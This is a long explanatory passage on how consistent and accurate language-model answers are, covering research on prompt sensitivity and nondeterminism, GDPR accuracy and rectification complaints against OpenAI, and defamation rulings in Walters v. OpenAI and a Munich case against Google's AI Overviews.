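Older models could be extremely sensitive to a prompt's formatting. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) recounts that Sclar and colleagues (2023) found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points when they changed only details such as capital letters and spacing. Large effects still appeared in 2025, when *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* reported that changing the character that separates a prompt's examples can shift accuracy by 30 points.

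Part of the effect comes from how answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions with twelve versions of the instructions. When they scored Gemma-2 by the probability it gave to each option, its accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemma-2 wrote out its answers and another model judged their meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Ganesh and colleagues also scored by probability, so their ambiguity figures may be too high.

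Even so, answers changed in Hua and colleagues' own human check. People marked answers to 300 questions, each asked with all twelve versions. The answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions and mixed for the other 27%. Agreement ranged from 52% on difficult science questions to 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Most of the agreement on SimpleQA was probably on wrong answers, because the model in that check, GPT-4.1-mini, gets only about 16% of SimpleQA questions right.

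The closest test of the view in everyday conditions is *Same Question, Different Answers*, by Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026). They reworded open questions, filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning, and compared the verdicts on thirteen models' answers. People who checked about 1,250 of the pairs agreed that 92–98% had exactly the same meaning. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the original questions right and averaged 37.4% across all the wordings. But for 29.7% of the questions, its answers to different wordings got different verdicts. The possible verdicts were correct, incorrect and not attempted, so some of these differences were between a wrong answer and no answer. The figures were lower, about 15% and 8%, on two sets of mathematics problems, where the model can work out the answer. Among six models of one family, larger models and those that reasoned at length before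 answering were more consistent.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found more stability on moral questions. Five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same verdict on both wordings in nine or ten of ten pairs of paraphrases. Ten pairs are too few to estimate a precise rate, and models that are stable on moral questions may not be stable on obscure facts.

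The best evidence on the newest models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study that tested eighteen models on 136 groups of easy tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Each group has an original prompt and three close variants, and each model attempted every prompt six times. The researchers calculated the chance that four randomly chosen attempts at one prompt would all be right, then multiplied the four chances in a group to find the chance that all sixteen attempts would be right. This measure is demanding, because if a model gets five of its six attempts at a prompt right, the chance that four chosen at random are all right is only one in three.

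| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one prompt, all right | Sixteen attempts across four prompts, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was almost perfectly consistent when given the same prompt repeatedly, and its drop to 92.4% came mainly from prompts it got wrong every time. Averaged over all the models, about half the shortfall in the last column came from prompts that a model never got right, and the rest from prompts it got right only sometimes.

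These results do not isolate the effect of wording. Some variants change the correct answer as well as the phrasing, so they are closely related tasks rather than paraphrases. Four prompts also give a model more chances to fail than one. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.5% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all four 90.4% of the time, close to its actual score. Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that had made earlier models fail, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. Still, passing one prompt was a poor predictor of passing the others in its group. In one group about spatial reasoning, fifteen of the eighteen models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three.

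### Why the same prompt can get different answers

A model's answer can change even when the prompt does not, and sampling is not the only reason. Thinking Machines ran the same prompt about Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times.

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

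A server handles requests from many users in batches. When a batch is small, the software may split one long sum between several processors to keep them all busy, which changes the order of addition and can slightly change the result. Users can't control this, because the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The difference usually has no effect on the answer, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first, and everything after that token may then be different.

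Fixing the order of addition removes this variation but slows the model down. In Thinking Machines' speed test of a smaller model, a thousand requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that changing the number or type of processors can also change the answer. It finds the problem is worst in models that reason at length, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning and a different final answer.

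A model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, even at temperature zero, which makes studies of rewording harder to interpret. If a researcher asks each version of a question once and the answers differ, the wording may not be the reason. Running each version several times, as Kelly and colleagues did, helps separate the effect of wording from the variation between runs.

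### A false answer can be perfectly stable

An obvious objection to the view is that consistent answers can be false. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that models repeat. They asked each question once at temperature zero and fifteen more times with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all sixteen answers were wrong and had the same meaning. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

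Self-consistent errors were also much harder to detect. One popular detection method samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings vary. Tan and colleagues scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On Llama3.1-8B's answers to the science questions, it scored 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones.

Ganesh and colleagues can accept all this. They require an answer to be both correct and stable, and they have a separate class for errors that persist. Someone still has to compare the answer with a reference. Rewording the question can expose a lucky guess about when Dr Lund joined her clinic, but it would not expose an error about a malpractice verdict that the chatbot repeats every time.

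Asking a different model is more promising. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues made a detector better at finding these errors by adding signals from a second model.

### A user sees one answer

Another objection is that a patient who reads "2016" has read a true statement. How the chatbot would have answered a reworded question is a fact about the chatbot and does not make the statement less true.

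As a partial reply, Faghih and colleagues note that different users word the same question differently. The public as a whole therefore gets the full range of answers, even though each person sees only one. If a thousand patients ask about Dr Lund and one in five equally common wordings produces the wrong year, about 200 of them will be misinformed. No patient can tell from the answer whether they have been misinformed.

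This is a good reason to measure consistency before relying on a chatbot, but it does not show that the answer "2016" is inaccurate. One view applies to a particular output and the other to a system over many prompts. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know how often patients will get the right year, whereas Dr Lund needs to know whether a particular statement about her is false so that she can have it corrected.

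The idea that all unstable answers deserve equal caution is harder to defend. Suppose a model answers a question in fifty formats, with 44 giving one answer and six giving another. Self-consistency is 0.78, so the question falls under randomness. It does so whether the 44 answers are right or wrong, although a user would get the truth 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. Ganesh and colleagues reason that a correct but unstable answer carries the same risk of a false one under another prompt, but the size of that risk varies. They also tried thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9, which move questions between classes without solving this problem. Faghih and colleagues avoid it by reporting the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording, the share it gets right in at least one, and its average accuracy across wordings.

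Chatbot developers also have to decide what a model should do when different wordings lead to different answers. It could decline to answer. In an experiment by Kalai and colleagues, models abstained if two attempts disagreed, which reduced both wrong and right answers. Faghih and colleagues instead had models write paraphrases of a question before answering it, hoping to bring out knowledge that the original wording had missed. Six of seven models gave more correct answers, but some also gave many more wrong ones because they declined less often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, and its wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%.

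## The view that accuracy depends on what the information is for: data protection law

If a chatbot tells patients that a tribunal found Dr Lund guilty of malpractice, she will want the company that runs it to correct the statement. In the European Union, she can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and gives people a right to have inaccurate information about themselves corrected. Whether information counts as inaccurate depends partly on what an organisation uses it for.

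The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. That person is the data subject, and the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle, requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". Controllers must take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for the purposes they are used for. Article 16, the right to rectification, lets data subjects demand a correction themselves.

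The regulation does not define "accurate". The accuracy principle dates back to the 1970s, and more than 120 countries have privacy laws with similar principles. But Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) found in *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion* that courts and scholars had rarely explained what the principle means. The UK's data protection regulator had written that it would usually be obvious whether data were accurate.

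### Wrong exam answers as accurate data

In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a candidate's exam script, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the answers were his personal data, and that their accuracy depended on the purpose for which the examiners had collected them. Examiners collect answers to find out what a candidate knows, so a wrong answer can be accurate data about the candidate because it reflects how well he did. Replacing it with the right answer would make the script a less accurate record of his performance.

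In the terms of Liu and colleagues' definition of hallucination, the purpose of the information determines the reference it should be compared with. A student who wants to learn from the exam script should compare it with a textbook, while someone checking the exam board's records should compare them with what the candidate wrote.

The purpose also affects how accurate the data need to be. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of a sequenced genome with a few errors in every million data points. If an organisation uses the genome only to identify someone, these errors make no difference, and it would be pointless to call the data inaccurate. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that "reasonable steps" might mean weighing the possible harm to the data subject against the cost of greater accuracy. If Dr Lund's starting year were recorded as 2015 instead of 2016, the error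 would matter little in a short biography on the clinic's website, but could matter a lot if her employer used that year to calculate her pension.

### Whether an opinion can be inaccurate

The statements that Dr Lund privately regrets the case and that she is among the region's best surgeons are also personal data. The Court of Justice has held that personal data can be subjective as well as objective (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025, *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*). Lawyers disagree about whether a subjective statement can be inaccurate. Some German commentators on the GDPR, including Tobias Herbst, think it cannot. On their view, an opinion depends on the interpretation of whoever holds it, so there is no objective reality to compare it with.

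Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius disagree. They define an opinion as an assertion reached by applying an interpretative framework to known facts, producing new facts that are probable but unproven. A doctor's diagnosis and a credit score both fit this definition. They argue that almost everything an algorithm infers about a person does too.

The argument starts from the facts behind an opinion, which everyone agrees must be accurate. A credit score based on another person's debts is defective whatever formula the lender uses. It is harder to show that the framework applied to those facts can also be inaccurate, but some frameworks are more reliable than others. This is why people trust a doctor's diagnosis over a layperson's, and why diagnosing broken ribs by smell would be unsound. Since the GDPR never required perfect accuracy, a court can ask whether a framework is accurate enough for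 its purpose. In some fields, the court could borrow an existing standard, such as the one doctors must meet to avoid liability for negligence.

Opinions can also come to look like facts as they pass between organisations. In *Khelili v. Switzerland*, the police had recorded a woman as a prostitute, which they had wrongly inferred from business cards they found on her. If the record had not shown where the label came from, other agencies would have taken it as a fact.

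One objection to extending the accuracy principle to opinions is that it would be redundant, because a business such as an insurer already loses money when it misjudges people. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius answer that a redundant duty does no harm, and that many controllers have no such incentive. Freedom of expression is a more serious concern, since the European Court of Human Rights protects even harsh and unproven claims in political debate. The GDPR partly allows for this through Article 85(2), which permits member states to exempt journalism and academic, artistic and literary expression from the principle.

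The argument is most convincing where people agree on a sound method. Its implications are less clear when a sound method gives a wrong result, as when a careful doctor misdiagnoses a rare disease, or when a bad method happens to give a right one. Judging the method shows whether the opinion was reasonable, which is not quite the same as whether it was accurate.

Someone checking the claim that Dr Lund is among the region's best surgeons would ask what it is based on. A ranking by complication rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, might be accurate enough for someone choosing a surgeon, but a ranking by how often websites mention her would not be. She has little reason to complain about praise, but the same test would apply if the chatbot had called her one of the worst.

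The claim about her regret may not be an opinion. If the chatbot drew on an interview in which Dr Lund said that she would handle the case differently today, the claim is an inference, and we can ask whether it is a fair one. If the chatbot drew on nothing, Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius would call the claim a fiction, because an opinion must be based on some facts. The company could not then defend it as a reasonable interpretation. Dr Lund, the only person who knows whether the claim is true, could also request rectification by writing to the company that she has no regrets.

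### What a chatbot's answers are for

If accuracy depends on purpose, a chatbot company might argue that its product exists to generate likely text, not to state facts. *Nowak* would then seem to help the company, because a false sentence about Dr Lund can still be likely text.

*AI hallucinations, EU GDPR, and the importance of cautious optimism* develops a version of this argument, suggesting that model outputs are not the kind of expression that people should judge as true or false, so the accuracy requirement may not apply to them directly. It suggests that they might be treated more like opinions or caricatures. The article concedes that this could justify other restrictions, and that companies should perhaps do more to present their models as tools that do not give factual information. *Ghosts in the Algorithm*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly stresses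 that models are not databases, to which the accuracy principle has traditionally applied.

But people do ask chatbots for facts, and companies know it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed this in its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). According to the law firm William Fry, the taskforce accepted that OpenAI processes data to train the model, not to provide accurate information. However, it also expected users to take ChatGPT's outputs as factually accurate, including outputs about individuals, so OpenAI had to make clear that the text might be biased or made up.

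ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* quotes the taskforce as saying that OpenAI's transparency measures, such as warning users, helped to prevent misunderstanding but did not satisfy the accuracy principle. These views were preliminary. Hummel (2024), in *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*, reported that national investigations were still under way and that the taskforce described its findings as a common denominator among the authorities.

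The taskforce's account of the purpose is easier to accept for training than for answering questions. A model can learn grammar from a false sentence as well as from a true one. When a patient asks who Dr Lund is, the company is using personal data for a different purpose, and the patient wants to know about the surgeon. The likely-text argument rests on treating the way a chatbot writes as the purpose for which people use it. A weather forecaster also works with probabilities, but the purpose of a forecast is to tell people about the weather.

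The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), consulted on the same issue in 2024. The ICO's *Generative AI third call for evidence* distinguishes accuracy in data protection law from statistical accuracy, which is how often a system's outputs are right. The ICO held that how accurate a model must be depends on what people will use it for, and that developers should tell users how reliable its outputs are. A tool for inventing plots could then be less accurate than one for checking surgeons' qualifications. Statistical accuracy alone would not protect Dr Lund, since a chatbot that is right about 99% of surgeons can still be wrong about her.

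### Whether the statement appears fictional or factual

In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen and Meyerdierks ask whether a hallucinated statement is personal data at all before asking whether it is accurate. They conclude that whether it is personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual.

Suppose a user asks for a crime story with Dr Lund as the villain, and the chatbot writes that a tribunal found her guilty. That sentence would appear fictional in the story but factual in answer to the question "Who is Dr Lund?" On this approach, only the answer to that question would fall under the GDPR.

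The story could also be acceptable under the *Nowak* approach, but because the sentence would be accurate enough for a work of fiction, even though it would still be personal data. The choice of approach matters because someone whose personal data are not involved has no rights under the GDPR, including the right to ask what a company holds about them. The legal definition covers "any information" relating to a person, so a court might well decide that a story about a named surgeon counts. The story may also stop looking like fiction when people copy parts of it. A reader who sees only the sentence about the tribunal may take it as a report.

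### The wrong date of birth

The first of two complaints by the Austrian privacy group noyb went to Austria's data protection authority on 29 April 2024. The group filed it on behalf of a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as its founder, Max Schrems. When asked for his date of birth, ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date instead of indicating that it lacked the information. Birthdays are among the facts that language models are most likely to get wrong, for the reasons Kalai and colleagues give.

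Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company refused and said correction was not possible. It could block answers to certain prompts, such as those with his name, but only by blocking all information about him. He had also asked for a copy of his data, and noyb said OpenAI failed to disclose what data it processed or where the data came from.

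In noyb's view, mistakes that are tolerable when a student uses ChatGPT for homework are unacceptable in information about individuals, and a system that cannot meet the legal standard should not generate such information. The group asked the authority to investigate, order OpenAI to comply and impose a fine.

The case has moved slowly. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment normally leads on cross-border cases. For OpenAI that country is Ireland. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement in May 2024. In June OpenAI replied to Schrems's access request, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. In September the Austrian authority decided that the case was not for Austria alone. The case reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission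 (DPC) in January 2025. The log listed it as pending in late 2025 and records no decision.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

The second complaint concerned a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never been a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he was the father of two boys, aged seven and ten, who had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It added that a court had convicted him of murdering them and attempting to murder his third son, and sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

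Nobody had ever accused Holmen of a crime. But he comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap between them is close to the one in the answer, according to the complaint by noyb (2025). A test that reported the percentage of correct claims would score the answer higher for these details. But they made the answer more dangerous for Holmen, because they helped to identify him and made the rest easier to believe.

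Holmen contacted OpenAI and got what noyb called a template answer. On 20 March 2025, noyb complained to the data protection authority in Norway, which applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area. Noyb argued that OpenAI had failed to take every reasonable step to ensure that the data were accurate, and cited the company's warning that its output "may not always be accurate". It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further) to produce accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on the use of his data and suggested a fine.

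By then OpenAI had released a version of ChatGPT that searches the web, and noyb accepted that this might make the story less likely to reappear. But the original conversation still existed, and Holmen feared what would happen if it circulated in his home town.

To try to keep the case in Norway, the complaint named OpenAI's American company as the controller and argued that the Dublin office mainly handled sales, while people in San Francisco made the decisions about the model. The attempt failed, and the DPC had become the lead authority by 30 June 2025, the date of the last entry in the case log. About 20 months after the filing, noyb still listed the case as pending.

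So neither complaint has produced a ruling on what the accuracy principle requires of a chatbot. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, Italy's is the only European authority to have published a final decision on GDPR violations linked to ChatGPT's launch period. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) sets out lessons from five years of supervising AI. Its observations on AI technologies have headings for subjects such as transparency, legal basis and children, but none for accuracy.

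### Whether a filter corrects the error

Rectification is simple when the error is in a record. If Dr Lund's clinic changes 2015 to 2016 in its database, everyone who looks up her starting year afterwards gets the right one. A chatbot may have no such entry to change. *The Right Tool for the Job* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot for a company's staff that invents a statement about an employee, who may then have no stored record to correct or erase. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that the GDPR assumes someone can locate an error and fix it, and adds that accurate training data do not guarantee accurate outputs.

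Deleting a conversation removes one copy of the error. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) observe in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that this does not stop the model from producing the same error for the next person. They consider it an open question whether a filter that blocks the error would satisfy the accuracy principle.

A filter on Dr Lund's name would stop ChatGPT from repeating the accusation against her when a prompt names her, but it would also block her real qualifications. A patient who asked about "the surgeon in the 2021 malpractice case" might still get the false verdict, because the question does not include her name. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, also warn that name-based filters on prompts or answers may fail. They think erasure and rectification may protect people better than libel claims, which focus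 on damages, but that the technical means of complying still need research.

Editing the model itself looks more like a correction. Nolte and colleagues used an existing editing method to change the answer that GPT-J 6B, a small model from before ChatGPT, gave about the last name of the US president. Afterwards the model gave the new answer to the test prompt, and its answer to an unrelated prompt stayed the same. But a related prompt still produced the old answer. A single demonstration on an old model can't establish how often edits fail today, but it does show why a company should test a correction with several wordings before telling someone that the error is gone.

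Companies can also try to remove someone's data before training. The DPC's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a complaint that began in the Netherlands, from someone who wanted to know what data OpenAI held about them and had used for training. OpenAI replied that its training data were not organised by person and had no index like a search engine's. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and found no instance of the complainant's, but such a search could not find all the information about them. OpenAI promised to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training. The complainant had earlier been dissatisfied with OpenAI's answers, but did not reply when the DPC asked whether the matter was settled, and the DPC treated the complaint as resolved.

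That remedy suits someone who objects to the use of true information. It would do less for Holmen, because a model can produce a false murder story that appears nowhere in its training data. Removing documents about him might even reduce the amount of correct information available to the model.

Regulators and scholars also dispute whether a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner says it does not, in a discussion paper that *Adaptive Chunking* (2026) reproduces in part. On this view, people can demand the correction or erasure of a model's outputs, but not changes to the model itself. Nolte and colleagues reply that models memorise some of their training text and can reproduce it. They compare a model to an image or music file, which can hold personal data even though nobody can read the data directly from the code. If they are correct, the rights to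 rectification and erasure can extend to information inside the model. Dr Lund could challenge the false verdict on either view, because both sides accept that the rules apply to outputs about identifiable people.

Article 5 of the GDPR requires companies to take every *reasonable* step, so a regulator might accept a filter if nothing better were possible. What is reasonable should also depend on the harm, if Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius are right about the balance. Blocking every answer about Schrems to suppress a wrong birthday seems excessive. Blocking every answer about Holmen, a private person whom ChatGPT had described as a child murderer, would be easier to justify, at least until OpenAI could show that the story no longer came up. But blocking an answer does not correct it, and Article 16 gives people a right to correction.

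### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may change the scope of these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposals to simplify its digital laws. The disputed change relevant here is to the definition of personal data, not the accuracy principle. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* reported in May 2026 that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, think the proposed definition goes further than existing case law and narrows people's protection.

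A narrower definition of personal data would affect accuracy indirectly, because people have a right to correct only personal data. It could matter most when a chatbot's answer names no one, such as one about a surgeon whom only her colleagues would recognise. It would probably make little difference to an answer like the one about Holmen, which gave his full name, his home town and the number of his sons.

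## The view that accuracy depends on what a reader would take the words to say: defamation law

In January 2026, anyone who searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam" could read that the shop was known for dubious business practices. The publisher disputed this but had no right to a correction under data protection law, because the GDPR gives rights to people, not companies. It went to court under the law that protects reputations, called defamation law in English-speaking countries, and largely won.

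A judge in a defamation case has to decide what a statement means before deciding whether it is true. The test is how a reasonable reader would understand the words in context, whatever the writer meant. If a chatbot writes that Dr Lund "got away with murder" at her tribunal, few readers will think she killed someone on purpose, but many will think she was at fault and escaped punishment. The judge then asks whether she was at fault. Researchers who test models also compare claims with facts, but a court uses the reader's understanding to determine what the claim is. This test suits text from a language model because there is no writer whose intentions a court could examine.

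### When a statement counts as false

Many false statements are not defamatory. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Delaware judge Adams (2026) lists five things a plaintiff must show: the statement is damaging, it reached someone else, it is about the plaintiff, the recipient would understand it as damaging, and it caused injury. The wrong year for Dr Lund's arrival at the clinic would not meet the first requirement, because it does not make anyone think less of her. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who got a false murder story by asking ChatGPT about himself, would have had to show that someone else also received it.

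In the United States, the Supreme Court explained the doctrine of substantial truth in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). Under this doctrine, small errors do not make a statement false if its "gist" or "sting" is true. A statement counts as false only if it would affect a reader's opinion differently from the truth. Suppose a tribunal had found Dr Lund guilty in 2020 and a chatbot gave the year as 2021. The statement would be substantially true, although a researcher checking dates would mark an error. In the actual example, the tribunal found her not guilty, and leaving out "not" completely changes what readers think of her.

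In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), a newspaper columnist had suggested that a school wrestling coach lied under oath, and the newspaper argued that this was only an opinion. The Court refused to protect every statement labelled as opinion, because "In my opinion, Jones is a liar" still implies that Jones has said something untrue. A statement is protected if it implies nothing that evidence could prove false, or if readers could not reasonably take it as stating actual facts. Calling Dr Lund one of the region's worst surgeons might be too vague to be defamatory, but "I think she lied to the tribunal" would not be too vague.

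Sometimes neither side can prove whether a statement is true. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), a newspaper had linked a businessman to organised crime, and state law required the newspaper to prove the link. The Supreme Court held instead that someone who sues a newspaper over a statement on a matter of public concern has to prove that the statement is false. The majority accepted that some false statements would go unpunished because nobody could disprove them. The Court did not decide whether the rule also covers defendants outside the media, so it is unclear how it applies to AI companies.

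In German law, by contrast, whoever makes a factual claim that damages someone's reputation generally has to show that it is true. If the records of Dr Lund's tribunal had burned and no witness remembered the verdict, she might well lose in the United States and win in Germany. A court has to decide for one side even in such a case, whereas a researcher can mark the claim as "unknown".

American plaintiffs must also prove fault. A private person usually has to show at least negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A company can therefore publish a false and damaging statement without being liable. The German publishers did not have to prove fault because they asked for an order to stop the statements, not for money.

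### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl was looking into a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. He gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint, the document that sets out the plaintiff's case, and asked for a description. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT answered that it could not open the link. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes several more failed attempts. ChatGPT then produced a summary in which the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money.

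Nobody had accused Walters of this. The summary wrongly said that a lawsuit had, so OpenAI could not have defended it as an accurate report of someone else's allegation.

Riehl had good reasons to doubt the summary. He was on the foundation's board, and Walters was one of its media spokespeople. The lawsuit was also more recent than the model's training data. Within about an hour and a half, he established that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

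Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. The court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, but on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the undisputed facts allow only one outcome. The law professor Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes much of the order and divides its reasoning into three grounds.

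The first was that the summary had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, the test is whether readers could reasonably understand a statement as describing "actual facts about the plaintiff", as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains. Cason applied this test to a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and knew from experience that it sometimes made things up. ChatGPT had also warned Riehl that it could not access the link and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed, according to a part of the order quoted by the think tank AEI. Cason added that Riehl had not in fact believed the accusation.

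Under this part of the ruling, the meaning of a sentence depends heavily on who reads it. A listener to Walters's programme who had never used ChatGPT and saw only a copy of the summary would have had none of Riehl's reasons to doubt it, so the same words might then have been defamatory.

The second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing it would hallucinate. Cason replied that this reasoning would make the company liable for every mistake, however much care it took. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He was a public figure, with an audience he put at 1.2 million for each 15-minute segment, so he also had to meet the stricter test of actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors were among the best in the industry, and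 Walters did not challenge this.

Goldman points out that a standard based on industry practice favours OpenAI, because the largest company mostly sets that practice. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* describes another approach, suggested in an outside brief in the case. A plaintiff would have to identify a reasonable design change that would have prevented the false output. Companies would then be liable only for avoidable errors, although it would be hard for someone outside the company to know which changes were feasible.

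The last ground was damages. Walters admitted that the summary had caused him no actual harm. He could not get punitive damages because he had not asked OpenAI for a retraction, which the law required.

Goldman thinks the ruling offers only limited guidance because the claim failed on every ground. OpenAI would have won even if Cason had decided that the summary stated facts about Walters. Still, her remarks on the warnings are the part of the ruling other AI companies are most likely to cite, as Google did a few months later.

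### The Munich injunction against Google

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes from web pages and that appear with search results. The plaintiffs in the Munich case, LG München I (2026), were a publishing house with twelve brands and its subsidiary GeraMond, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. The publishing house runs the online shop Verlagshaus24. When users typed the shop's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam".

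The overview on 20 January 2026 began with "Yes". It described the shop as known for dubious practices, listed subscription traps and frequent name changes among the signs of a scam, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. Six days later, a similar search produced a different text about unexpected bills for business listings or "premium packages" after supposed telephone calls that many customers could not remember. The first source listed for these claims was a law firm's warning about another company. The warning did not mention the publishers, and none of the linked pages connected them with that company.

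The publishers complained on 2 February, and Google sent them to an online form. A search on 10 February produced a similar overview. On 24 February, Google asked the publishers for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

Google argued that an AI Overview only displays what other websites say in another form. German courts generally hold a search engine responsible for other people's content only after someone has alerted it to an obvious violation, and Google wanted the same rule here. Google also said that the overviews had some basis in fact, because customers had complained online about unfulfilled subscriptions, unjustified payment demands and poor service.

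The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements because they answered the question in new words and a new structure, and made a connection that was in none of the sources. Google alone controlled the system and could have compared the overviews with the pages they drew on. If Google were not responsible, the publishers would have had nobody to sue over the false connection. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but this theory of liability unusual.

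Researchers would call the overview unfaithful to its sources, and this was a main reason the court treated it as Google's own statement. A faithful summary of a false article might be easier to defend, but the court also held Google responsible for claims that may have come from customer reviews, because the overview had reworded them.

#### Which claims the court stopped

The court assessed each statement separately. It classed a claim as fact if evidence could show whether it was true, and as opinion if the speaker's judgement dominated. When fact and opinion were inseparable, it treated the whole statement as opinion.

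| Claim about the publishers | Type | Injunction | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are known for scams or dubious practices | Opinion | Yes | It rested on the false connection |
| They have links to certain other companies | Fact | Yes | A sworn statement denied it, and Google had no evidence |
| They lure customers into subscription traps | Opinion | Yes | The customer reviews did not support it |
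| The shop bills people after calls that never took place | Fact | Yes | The source was about another company |
| They withhold paid content, ignore letters and often change names | Fact | Yes | Google had to prove it and did not |
| They work with a debt-collection company | Fact | No | The publishers had to disprove it and did not |
| They sell subscriptions by dubious means and collect debts | Reader's conclusion | No | The court did not find it in the overviews |

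The court had no reliable proof either way on the claims about withheld content and debt collection, so each outcome depended on who had the burden of proof. The court stopped the claim about withheld content because it would damage a business and Google could not show that it was true. It allowed the claim about debt collection because working with a debt collector is not damaging enough to shift the burden to Google, and the publishers' sworn statement did not mention it.

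The refusal in the last row is surprising. The first overview, which the judgment reproduces, ends with a warning about a known scam that sells subscriptions in a dubious way and collects debts. The court may have read this warning as describing the scam and not the publishers, but it does not explain this. It says only that readers might draw such a conclusion, and that Google need not prevent every unfavourable opinion they form.

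#### Opinions that nobody holds

German constitutional law protects opinions even when they are harsh or unfounded, and the court repeated that an opinion cannot be true or false. It still prohibited two opinions in the AI Overviews because they rested on false or missing facts, and because an algorithm had produced them, so they did not express a conviction that anyone had reached. In the court's view, offering AI Overviews is mainly a business activity and only secondarily, if at all, a way for Google to take part in public debate. The court therefore gave Google's freedom of expression less weight against the publishers' reputation.

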